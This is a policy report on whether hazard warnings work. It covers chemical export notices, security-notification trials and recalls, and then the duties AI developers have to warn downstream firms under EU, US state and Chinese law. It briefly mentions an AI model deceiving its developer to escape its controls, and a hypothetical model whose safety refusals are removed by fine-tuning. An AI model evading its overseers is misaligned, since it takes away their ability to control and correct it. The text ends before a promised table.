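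The EU also keeps adding chemicals to its rules, which makes trends over several years hard to interpret. When it bans a pesticide that its factories already export, those exports start to count as trade in a banned product, even if the factories ship no more of it. Neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, triggered many notices after the EU brought them under the rules, according to *ECHA recommends more transparency in the trade of hazardous chemicals*. But the total number of export notifications fell slightly over the period reviewed, while more substances came to need the importing country's explicit consent. Neither the number of notices nor the tonnage shows whether anyone changed their mind after reading a notice.

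### What importing governments decided

Import responses are the best record of how governments decide when the secretariat asks them to. Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso counted 120 decisions on the insecticide aldrin since 1993. Governments refused imports in 113, accepted them in four and accepted them with conditions in three. All 40 decisions made after 2004 were refusals.

Importing countries were willing to refuse aldrin, but this was an easy case because the Stockholm Convention was already eliminating the chemical, so few of them still wanted it. Selin notes that a government may prohibit a chemical for domestic legal, political or economic reasons unrelated to a treaty. To show that the information mattered, researchers would need to find governments that changed their policy after receiving it and ask what persuaded them.

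Many governments don't reach a decision on time. In June 2026, 109 parties, about two thirds of the total, had at least one response outstanding. A country that has missed a response for one chemical counts the same as a country that has missed dozens, so this figure doesn't show what share of all responses is missing.

Even less is known about what happens to export notifications, which don't require a decision. Under the procedure that Zenié and colleagues describe, EU officials emailed the notices to the importing authority with an explanatory note, and used fax or post if email failed. The first notice might arrive only 15 days before the shipment was due to leave, so the chemical could already have been on its way by the time a missing acknowledgement prompted a second notice. An acknowledgement proves only that the notice arrived, not that an official assessed the hazard, contacted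 the importer or warned the people who would use the product.

### The missing evidence on harm

None of these studies measures poisonings, cancers or river pollution. A fall in tonnage is a poor substitute for measuring harm, because a small amount of a very toxic pesticide can do more damage than a large amount of a milder one. The risk also depends on who handles the pesticide. The 7 per cent fall could have prevented many injuries if it came from villages where people spray by hand, but it may have protected few people if it came mainly from large farms with enclosed tractors.

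The treaty could also reduce harm in ways that do not appear in trade data. A government might use a guidance document to ban backpack spraying or require better labels while imports stay the same. But refusing imports could push farmers towards smuggled products with no labels, and the resulting fall in official imports would look like a success.

According to Selin, the parties have never formally evaluated whether the Convention works, although parties to the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention have repeatedly evaluated theirs. An evaluation of harm would need hospital or poison-centre records from before and after a country's decision, and from similar countries that decided differently. The import responses could supply the dates of these decisions, but the health records would be much harder to find in many of the countries the Convention was meant to protect.

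## When does a warning change what its recipient does?

A warning makes its recipients more likely to act, but in most experiments the majority still do nothing. Studies of the chemicals trade could not separate the effect of a notice from the other changes that occur when a country joins a treaty. Computer security researchers can isolate the effect of a notice because they decide at random who receives one, then check from outside whether the recipient has fixed the problem. Their experiments are the closest tested case to warning firms that use AI models, because the recipients run software that someone else wrote and are told by a stranger that it is dangerous.

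### Trials with a control group

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory, including its secret keys. Three weeks later, researchers scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. They found 4,648 contact addresses for the affected networks and split them at random, writing to half on 28 April and to the rest on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8 per cent of the second, which had not yet been notified. Both groups later reached about 57 per cent, but both had received the notice by then, so the experiment can't show how many would never have acted without one.

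*Didn’t You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) tested notices about more ordinary problems than Heartbleed, which was front-page news. The study covered over 24,000 websites. Some had left open to the public a folder from Git, a tool that records every version of a program's code, so a stranger could download the code and search it for passwords. Others ran old versions of WordPress, a publishing system, with flaws that a free update would remove. The researchers sent six groups different versions of an email, followed by two reminders, and sent a seventh group nothing. Six weeks later, about 24 per cent of the notified Git sites were safe, compared with 13 per cent of the control group. For WordPress the figures were 17 and 14 per cent, and only one of the six emails had a statistically clear effect.

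The WordPress campaign persuaded about 3 per cent of its recipients. Without a control group, the figure would have appeared to be 17 per cent, because WordPress can update itself and owners also update or close their sites for unrelated reasons. Notices make more difference when no routine update will solve the problem. In a 2016 experiment on 44,790 websites, 12.6 per cent of notified owners fixed flaws specific to their own site within about a month, compared with 2.2 per cent of owners who were not notified.

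Two other trials found larger effects. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes notices to hosting providers, which rent out server space, about malicious PDFs on their machines. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) describes a trial on 4,754 websites with a faulty privacy setting that exposed their owners to legal liability. Maass (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns*, gives that trial's results after the first notice.

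| Problem | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, first eight days | 40% | 27% | 13 |
| Flaws specific to one website | 13% | 2% | 10 |
| Open Git folder | 24% | 13% | 11 |
| Old WordPress version | 17% | 14% | 3 |
| Malicious PDF files | 30% | 6% | 24 |
| Privacy setting, notice by email | 34% | 7% | 27 |
| Privacy setting, notice by letter | 44% | 7% | 37 |

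The differences use unrounded figures. The rows cover different periods and count repairs differently, so they don't rank the problems precisely. Notices helped in every row, but most recipients still did not act. The newest trial, *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026), studied 581 German websites that attackers had broken into. Notified owners repaired their sites significantly more often than owners in the control group, but 58 per cent of the notified sites remained compromised after two notices.

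### Where recipients drop out

One of the six emails that Stock and colleagues sent contained a logo hosted on their own server, so they could see when somebody opened the message. They sent this version to 1,548 sites with an open Git folder. Recipients opened it at 490 of those sites, requested the detailed report on the problem at 129 of the 490, and fixed the problem at 96 of the 129. Among the 2,370 WordPress sites, recipients opened the email at 642, requested the report at 96 of those, and fixed the problem at 32 of the 96.

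More warnings were lost before anyone read them than at any later stage. The researchers couldn't reach 13 to 15 per cent of the sites because every address they tried bounced. Spam filters probably removed many more messages. The logo in the email loaded for 45 per cent of Git sites whose mail went through Microsoft's servers, but for only 10 per cent of those whose mail went through Google's. Some people read email without loading images, so these figures understate how many opened it, but that doesn't explain the large gap between the two providers.

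A contact list can also become outdated before the notices are sent. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) studied publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. The servers' internet addresses changed so quickly that notifying the current operators once would protect only a small share of the exposed servers over time.

Recipients who read the warning differed in what they could do about it. About three quarters of the Git operators who saw the full report fixed the problem, but only about a third of the WordPress owners did. Git is a programmer's tool, while people with no technical training can set up a WordPress site. When Stock and colleagues asked 360 WordPress owners why they had done nothing after reading the report, only 15 replied. Six thought the fix was unnecessary, some because they planned to stop using WordPress. Others feared that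 an update would break additional software on the site, or said they had only registered the domain name and did not run the site. In a separate survey, about half of the respondents said a single person handled security for their website, and 5 per cent said nobody did.

A recipient can also act on a warning and remain exposed. After Heartbleed, a site had to patch its software and then replace the secret key that an attacker might already have stolen. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable two days after the announcement, most had patched within a month, but only one in ten had replaced its security certificate, the file that links the key to the site. Of those that did replace it, 14 per cent reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection, although a count of recipients who responded would include them.

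Recipients' willingness to act depends partly on who gets hurt. The hacked German sites in Hennig's trial looked normal to their owners because only visitors who arrived through certain search results were redirected to fake pharmacies or casinos. Of 42 owners interviewed who had not repaired their sites, many had overlooked the notice or taken it for spam, and some did not think the break-in mattered to their business. In another experiment in 2016, researchers warned network operators about three kinds of problem. Notices led to repairs when the operator's own industrial equipment or network was exposed, but had no measurable effect when the operator's computers were helping criminals to flood other people's websites with traffic. Earlier campaigns had already warned many operators in this last group, so the remaining ones may have been the most negligent. But they also had the least to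 lose, so the result is also consistent with people responding less to warnings about harm to strangers.

### Sender, channel and wording

Researchers have tried for years to write more effective notices, with modest results. Hennig and colleagues had three senders (a university, the website's hosting provider and the German government's computer emergency team) use three versions of a message. One version warned of technical consequences, another warned of damage to the owner's reputation, and the third mentioned neither. Neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference. But the trial had only about 65 sites for each combination of sender and message, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

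The trial on privacy settings was larger and did find differences. After a first notice that only mentioned visitors' privacy, 30 per cent of owners corrected the setting. This rose to 43 per cent when the notice cited the EU's data protection law, and to 50 per cent when it also mentioned fines. A letter from a university's law group that mentioned fines worked best, with 61 per cent of recipients correcting the setting, compared with 18 per cent for an email from computer scientists about privacy. A threat of legal liability therefore seems to motivate people more than a vague risk to reputation, but a sender can only make that threat when the law supports it.

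Trust was a recurrent problem. Respondents to Stock's survey said they had never heard of Saarland University, which sent the notices, and that a link in an unexpected email looked like fraud. Some had searched for the researchers online before believing them. A sender can avoid the suspicious link by putting the whole explanation in the message, and Hennig's review of earlier trials found that detailed messages do better. But more detail does not help every reader. *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (2025) asked 130 people to judge security notices written by a language model for owners of internet-connected household devices. Every group, from novices to experts, preferred notices of intermediate complexity. Novice-level notices worked better when they were longer, while expert-level notices worked slightly better when short. These results reflect how motivated participants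 said they felt, not whether they went on to repair a device.

Other channels take more work than email and lead to few extra repairs. Stock and colleagues took 1,000 sites that had not reacted to email and tried to contact them by post, telephone, web form, social media or an address on the site itself. They reached 364. Letters and telephone calls worked best among the Git sites, where about a quarter of recipients looked at the report. The researchers also sent a second email to 91 recipients, using addresses they had looked up by hand, but none of them looked at the report. The effort took about 60 hours and led to 19 repairs, or roughly three hours per repair. That much work would be feasible for a warning to 40 chemical plants but not for one to 40,000 websites.

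### Warning an intermediary

A sender who can't find the operators can ask somebody else to pass the warning on, but each intermediary may fail to do so. In the 2016 experiment with network operators, notices sent directly led 9.8 per cent of contacts with a misconfigured firewall to start repairs within two days. When the researchers wrote to national computer emergency teams instead, the figure was 3.1 per cent. When they asked the US team to inform its foreign counterparts, it was 1.4 per cent, no better than sending nothing. One foreign team that should have received the information said it never had.

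*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports a much better result from notifying national teams, in this case about a flaw that let strangers alter entries in the internet's address system. In the second of three campaigns, the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and gave them a web page where each could compare its progress with the others'. By the end, 98 per cent of the vulnerable domains and 54 per cent of the vulnerable servers were safe. Only about 2 per cent of the teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate. The researchers notified every national team with a vulnerable system in its territory, so they had no unnotified countries to compare with, and some of the repairs might have happened anyway. Still, the public comparison gave the teams a reason to act that a private email does not provide.

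Hosting providers are another intermediary, because they have contact details for their customers and can often change or switch off a customer's site. Ten providers account for almost 47 per cent of the exposed servers that *Ollama in the Wild* observed, after weighting. The study recommends that providers search their networks for such servers and notify the customers concerned, and that the software's developers give users instructions for safer remote access, including a login.

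Yet providers often decide that the problem described in a warning is not theirs to fix. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. Most received security notices regularly and had ways of handling them. They would remove a fraudulent page or a piece of malware, but they usually left the weakness that had let the attacker in, because they considered the customer's software to be the customer's responsibility. A customer who pays a few dollars a month also does not bring in enough to cover an hour of a technician's time. The providers blamed careless owners, though other research finds that many owners don't know how to make the repairs. These obstacles may be why repair rates have stayed at 20 to 30 per cent on average despite years of work on the wording of notices.

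### When ignoring the warning has a cost

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied 1,688 customers of an internet provider who had vulnerable equipment at home. The provider emailed some of them and put others in quarantine, which restricts a customer's connection until the problem is solved. Of the quarantined customers, 87 per cent fixed the problem, compared with 76 per cent of those who only got an email. Even the email did far better than the notices that university researchers send to strangers, perhaps because people pay more attention to their own internet provider. But the problems also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the sender mattered.

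A deadline can make the notice redundant. When web browsers were about to stop trusting certificates issued by the security company Symantec, website owners who kept theirs risked visitors seeing an alarming error page. According to Hennig's review, about 90 per cent of owners had replaced their certificates after 40 days, whether or not researchers had written to them. They already knew about the problem and could not ignore it.

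These cases go beyond notification under the chemicals treaties, because quarantine is a temporary ban and a fine makes one of the recipient's choices illegal. The cases suggest that many people who ignore a warning understand it well enough but have more urgent things to do.

### Product recalls

Recall notices give owners a specific action to take, usually at the maker's expense. American carmakers must write to the registered owners of a defective vehicle and repair it for free. But the US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that owners had brought in only about 65 per cent of recalled vehicles on average. Owners move house, sell the car or decide that a free repair is not worth the time.

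The results are much worse for household products, which have no register of owners. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the correction rate for recalled products at about 65 per cent overall, but at about 6 per cent for those already in consumers' hands. The overall rate is higher because makers and shops still held much of the stock and could take it off sale. Some consumers had probably thrown the product away without telling anyone, so the 6 per cent figure understates how many hazards were removed. Even so, a notice works best before the product is sold, when a few firms with inventory records control most of it.

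### Proposition 65

A warning can also reduce harm even if almost nobody who reads it acts on it. Under Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, a business with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state links to cancer or reproductive harm. The business can still sell the product. It need not warn about a carcinogen if it can show that lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer case per 100,000 people.

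In California, private citizens can sue a business that fails to warn, and they keep a quarter of any civil penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. Putting up a sign is much cheaper than defending a lawsuit or proving that an exposure is small. Californians therefore see similar warnings in car parks, hotels and furniture shops, with no indication of how large the risk is. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when the beans roast. The state exempted coffee the following year. People who see warnings everywhere have little reason to treat any one of them as important.

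Manufacturers respond to warning-label laws because a label can reduce sales and a missing label can bring a lawsuit. After California listed 4-MEI, a by-product in some caramel colourings, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their suppliers change how they made the colouring in 2012 so that their drinks would not need a warning. The law gave the companies a precise target, since a drink below the threshold needs no label. After the change, even shoppers who had never heard of 4-MEI drank less of it.

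Cases like this prove that the mechanism exists, but not how much it reduces disease. A firm can replace a listed chemical with a similar one not yet listed. Makers of till receipts replaced the hormone disruptor BPA with its close relative BPS, which California later listed too. The pressure to replace a chemical disappears when a maker has no substitute, or when so many competing products carry the same warning that shoppers can't avoid it.

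### Targeted transparency

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer a theory of why some disclosures work. They use the term "targeted transparency" for a rule that makes an organisation publish specific facts to reduce a specific risk. In their account, the organisation publishes the facts, people use them to make different choices, and the organisation notices the change and improves its product or conduct to win those people back. If any step fails, the rule doesn't reduce the risk.

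Warnings most often fail at two steps. People must receive the facts when they are making a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide. The organisation the warning is about must also be able to see how people respond and have a reason to care. Los Angeles met both conditions in 1998 when it required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Customers could read the letter without stopping, and a restaurant owner with a C could see them walk past. The US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts failed because people could not tell what to do differently when the level changed from yellow to orange.

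The restaurant grades are the most famous success, but the evidence for them has weakened. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores had improved and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20 per cent. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found that a salmonella outbreak before the grades came in accounted for the apparent fall in admissions. The theory explains why restaurants responded to the grades, but their response may not have made anyone healthier.

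The cycle also helps explain the security experiments. The hosting companies that Stivala interviewed had a routine for removing malicious files but none for repairing a customer's software. A notice about a malicious PDF fits the existing routine, which may be one reason that trial did well. Most security notices lack the second half of the cycle, in which the sender improves its product in response to recipients, because the sender is a researcher with no product to improve. An export notification affects the seller more directly, since the exporter loses a sale if the importing government refuses the chemical.

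### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure fail so consistently that lawmakers should mostly give them up. They criticize notices meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complicated decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or consenting to surgery. Most people don't read these notices, and many who do can't understand them. People would often rather follow somebody's advice than make the decision themselves.

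They also identify two problems of volume. A single disclosure is long because a complicated choice involves many facts. It also competes with all the others a person receives, so a notice that would be manageable on its own becomes one of hundreds. Lawmakers rarely consider this burden. A disclosure rule costs the government almost nothing and offends few people, so lawmakers can easily adopt one instead of a measure that would work.

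Critics of the book reply that simpler notices could solve much of this. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt it, because a short notice about a complicated choice has to leave out facts that matter. In a later experiment by Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, simplified privacy notices hardly changed what people understood or were willing to reveal. Hennig's interviews also support the point about volume, since the owners lost the warning among their daily spam.

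A disclosure can also succeed when few people read it. Richard Craswell, a law professor, distinguishes disclosures meant to help individual buyers choose from those meant to change what sellers offer. A survey showing that shoppers ignore a label is weak evidence that the second kind fails, as Proposition 65 illustrates. Journalists, insurers and purchasing departments may also read a disclosure on other people's behalf. A hospital's buyer who reads a safety report once can protect thousands of patients.

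The objection is strongest for amateurs facing a rare decision and weaker for professionals who make similar decisions every week. The difference between Git and WordPress operators fits this pattern. Warned recipients acted more often than unwarned ones in every randomised trial in the table, which contradicts the most sweeping version of the objection. But an effect of 3 or even 37 percentage points is a poor reason to give up a stronger measure if one is available and the harm is serious.

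### Five conditions, multiplied

These findings can be combined in a simple calculation. For a warning to prevent harm through its recipients, it has to reach them, and they have to understand it, be able to act on it and be willing to act because of it. The harm must also be of a kind that their action would prevent. If each share applies only to the recipients who met the previous condition, the total effect is the product:

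share of harm avoided = share reached × share who understand × share able to act × share willing × share of the harm under recipients' control

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Condition | Share | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by the warning | 0.8 | 80% |
| Understand it | 0.7 | 56% |
| Able to act | 0.6 | 34% |
| Willing to act because of it | 0.5 | 17% |
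| Harm under recipients' control | 0.9 | 15% |

The warning prevents only about 15 per cent of the harm, even though four of the five shares are above one half, because the shares are multiplied together. If recipients control only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because most of it comes from people who misuse the product on purpose, the last share falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the warning prevents less than 2 per cent. Even if every recipient read the warning, understood it and followed it exactly, it could not prevent more than 10 per cent.

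The calculation also helps senders decide what to improve. Raising willingness from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the result by a fifth, to about 18 per cent, while raising reach from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth, to 17 per cent. If equal gains take equal effort, raising the lowest share helps most. Senders tend to work on the wording and the contact list because they control these, but the main obstacle may be that recipients have no staff or no reason to care.

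Stock and colleagues similarly divided success into reading the email, becoming aware of the problem and fixing it. For the Git sites, 32 per cent opened the email, 26 per cent of those asked for the report and 74 per cent of those made the repair, so about 6 per cent completed all three steps. But the repair rate was 11 percentage points higher among notified sites than in the control group. Some operators learned enough from the email to fix the problem without the report, and others may have read it without loading the logo. Multiplying the rates for each step can therefore underestimate a warning's effect when recipients can skip a step.

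The formula can also give too high a figure, because it treats all recipients as responsible for equal amounts of harm. If one factory causes 90 per cent of a river's pollution and nine workshops cause the rest, a warning that persuades only the workshops changes what nine of the ten recipients do but prevents only a tenth of the harm. The sender should weight each recipient by the harm they could prevent. The formula also assumes that anyone who acts removes the hazard completely, but the sites that reused their old keys after Heartbleed did not.

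The most important thing the product of the five shares omits is how makers respond to the duty to warn. Proposition 65, for example, reduced exposure to 4-MEI before any shopper had to read a label. If, again for illustration, the duty leads makers to remove 30 per cent of the harm and recipients then prevent 2 per cent of what is left, the total reduction is about 31 per cent, nearly all of it due to the makers.

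## What must AI developers already tell the firms and people who use their models?

AI developers must tell the firms that build on their models a good deal about how the models work, but they seldom have to warn those firms about dangers discovered after release. Under most current laws, they report such dangers to regulators instead.

Suppose a developer released a language model three months ago, and a software firm fine-tuned a copy to draft clinical notes. The developer now discovers that after a few hours of extra training, the model stops refusing requests and gives accurate advice on making a nerve agent. Nobody has yet misused it this way. The software firm would want to know, at least so it could guard its copy better. Whether anyone must tell the firm depends on where the developer does business, how it released the model and, in some places, whether someone has been hurt.

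### Documentation for downstream providers in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for the systems that firms build with them. The main duty towards downstream providers is in *Article 53*, which the European Commission publishes online as amended. It requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market to prepare and share up-to-date documentation with firms that intend to build on the model. The documentation must give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

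This duty began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). The duty covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

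*Annex XII* of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the format of its inputs and outputs, its licence, the tools needed to integrate it and information about its training data. The list does not include test results, known dangers, past incidents or precautions. An export notification under the Rotterdam Convention, by contrast, must cover hazards and precautions. Regulators, unlike downstream firms, can ask for a separate file that must contain the results of the model's evaluations.

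One can reasonably argue that the developer in the example must still add its discovery to the documentation, because Annex XII is only a minimum and refusals that disappear after a few hours of training are surely a limitation of the model. But the duty is to make the documentation available, which a developer can do without writing to anyone. The developer may also withhold trade secrets, and Article 53 has no equivalent of the Rotterdam Convention's list of safety information that can't be kept confidential.

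The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives more detail. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes its main steps. A developer fills in a standard documentation form, keeps old versions of it for ten years and publishes contact details for requests. The developer must give downstream providers up-to-date information within 14 days of a request. The form marks which entries are for downstream providers and which are only for regulators.

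The weakness is that the downstream firm has to ask. The makers of the clinical-notes tool probably read the documentation when they chose the model. If they don't know that anything has changed, they have no reason to ask for it again, so the 14-day deadline doesn't help them.

Firms that do ask may still not get what they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to set out questions a firm would have to answer before using another company's model to sort job applications. It concludes that such firms have difficulty obtaining the technical information they need to prove compliance, both before and after launch, even though they are legally responsible for the finished system. The employer that uses the system may then struggle to supervise it. The paper analyses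 only one type of system and does not show how often developers refuse requests.

### The exemption for open models

The documentation duties do not apply to a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption makes some sense, because anyone can inspect such a model. But nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the model can help make a nerve agent. That takes testing, and most firms that download a model lack the experts to do it.

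Models with systemic risk lose the exemption. These are the most capable general-purpose models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

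The developer therefore owes the software firm no documentation if the firm fine-tuned a smaller open model, but the firm can request the documentation if the model has systemic risk.

The software firm could also discover the danger first, since its own fine-tuning might have weakened the refusals. Under the Act, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties. But Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects this to happen to very few downstream developers. Most firms that weaken a model's safeguards would have no duty under the model rules to tell its original developer.

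### Reports to the AI Office

Developers of models with systemic risk have an additional duty to report serious incidents. *Article 55* requires them to send relevant information about an incident, and possible ways to correct it, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay". It does not list downstream firms as recipients.

The nerve-agent discovery would not count as a serious incident, because nobody has been harmed. The Act limits the term to events that lead to outcomes such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

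Under the Code of Practice, a discovery of this kind can require a developer to update the AI Office. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives the office a report on each model's systemic risks and safeguards. If new evidence undermines the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, the developer must revise the report and send it to the office within five business days of completing the revision. For actual incidents, the reporting deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code treats downstream firms mainly as sources of information, since developers are supposed to tell them how to report incidents.

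The AI Office can't freely forward what it receives, because the Act makes information obtained under Article 55 confidential, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant chapter. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed warning about removing refusals would also help people who want to remove them. But the software firm only needs to know that its copy has become more dangerous and what precautions to take.

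Signatories must publish summaries of their risk report and its updates if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The software firm may first learn of the danger from this summary, but only if someone there checks the developer's website.

### High-risk systems

The Act comes closest to hazard notification in its rules on high-risk AI systems. These systems include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for sensitive tasks such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act lists the sensitive tasks in its Annex III, which is unrelated to Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention, a list of chemicals.

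A high-risk system must come with instructions that describe foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers.

Article 20 requires the provider to tell these recipients about a breach of the rules, but does not expressly require it to tell deployers about a risk that involves no breach. If a system presents a risk, the provider must investigate and tell the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police product safety. The gap in notice to deployers may be small in practice, because a dangerous system will usually also break the Act's rules on risk management. It could still matter if the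 danger was unknown when the provider assessed the system.

Other firms in the supply chain mostly have to pass information back towards the provider. Importers (Article 23) and distributors (Article 24) must check that a system complies before they supply it, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). *Art. 24* of the Act requires a distributor that finds a risk at that stage to tell the provider or importer, and to take corrective action if it has already supplied a system that breaks the rules.

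Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, a deployer that thinks a high-risk system may present a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Employers must tell workers before they use a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps make decisions about them. For example, an employer must tell a job applicant that software ranked her application, but nobody has to tell her about the software's known faults.

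The clinical-notes tool may not be high-risk, since drafting notes is not on the list of sensitive tasks. Even for a high-risk system, Article 20 binds the company that provides the system, which may not be the developer of the underlying model.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, strengthened the links between these companies but postponed the rules that contain those links. The high-risk rules now apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

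A system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same design. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without having to notify anyone under Article 20. If public authorities are meant to use the system, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

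The Omnibus also rewrote Article 25, which applies when one firm changes another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance. This is the Act's most explicit duty to tell another firm about a product's faults. But it doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a line in the terms of service might be enough to do that.

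A separate paragraph does apply to model developers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies the model inside it, setting out the information and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, firms that break either rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

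A hospital software company could use such an agreement to demand prompt warnings about newly discovered dangers, but a start-up negotiating with one of the largest AI developers will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The requirement is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't sign an agreement with a firm that downloaded its model anonymously.

Even a developer that shares everything it knows may not be able to warn a deployer about the risks of an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After improvements, the agent performed much better at Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal,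 where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A warning based only on the tests at Anthropic's offices would have missed much of this. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve the problem of responsibility split among several firms.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on public notice. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Deployers can read this information on the developer's website without asking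 for it, and it covers dangers that Annex XII of the EU's Act leaves out.

But the report is due when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so a discovery three months later does not require a new one. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not keep repeating that its model's refusals are robust, though it could stay silent.

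Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most qualifying incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, but hasn't yet done so for an attacker, does not qualify.

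Deployers do not receive the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state can share them with other parts of government, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without identifying details. A deployer could learn from that summary that an incident had occurred, but not whether it involved the model the deployer uses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, so New York's regulators will hear about incidents sooner than California's. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the law does not require developers to send them to deployers as well.

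### China's rules on content and software flaws

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public, including through a programming interface. A provider must explain whom its service is for and how people may use it. A provider that discovers illegal content must also stop producing and spreading it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. These duties to respond depend on what the service has produced, so a danger that appears only after someone retrains a copy of the model may not trigger them. The measures don't require the provider to warn other firms that use the same model.

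Chinese rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, require the maker of a network product to report a security vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If users need to install an update, the maker must also promptly tell those who may be affected about the risk and the remedy. The rules count downstream manufacturers as users. A flaw in the software that runs an AI model could fall under these rules, but it is much less clear that a model's weak refusals of harmful requests would.

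The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, imposes a similar duty. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell affected users when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or a severe incident has compromised its security. Lawmakers in both places have thus required companies to warn customers about security flaws found after sale, which customers can usually fix with an update, but have not clearly extended the duty to dangerous abilities in an AI model.

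### One dangerous capability under each law

The table shows how these rules apply to the nerve-agent discovery, assuming the model is large enough for each law to cover it and nobody has been harmed yet.

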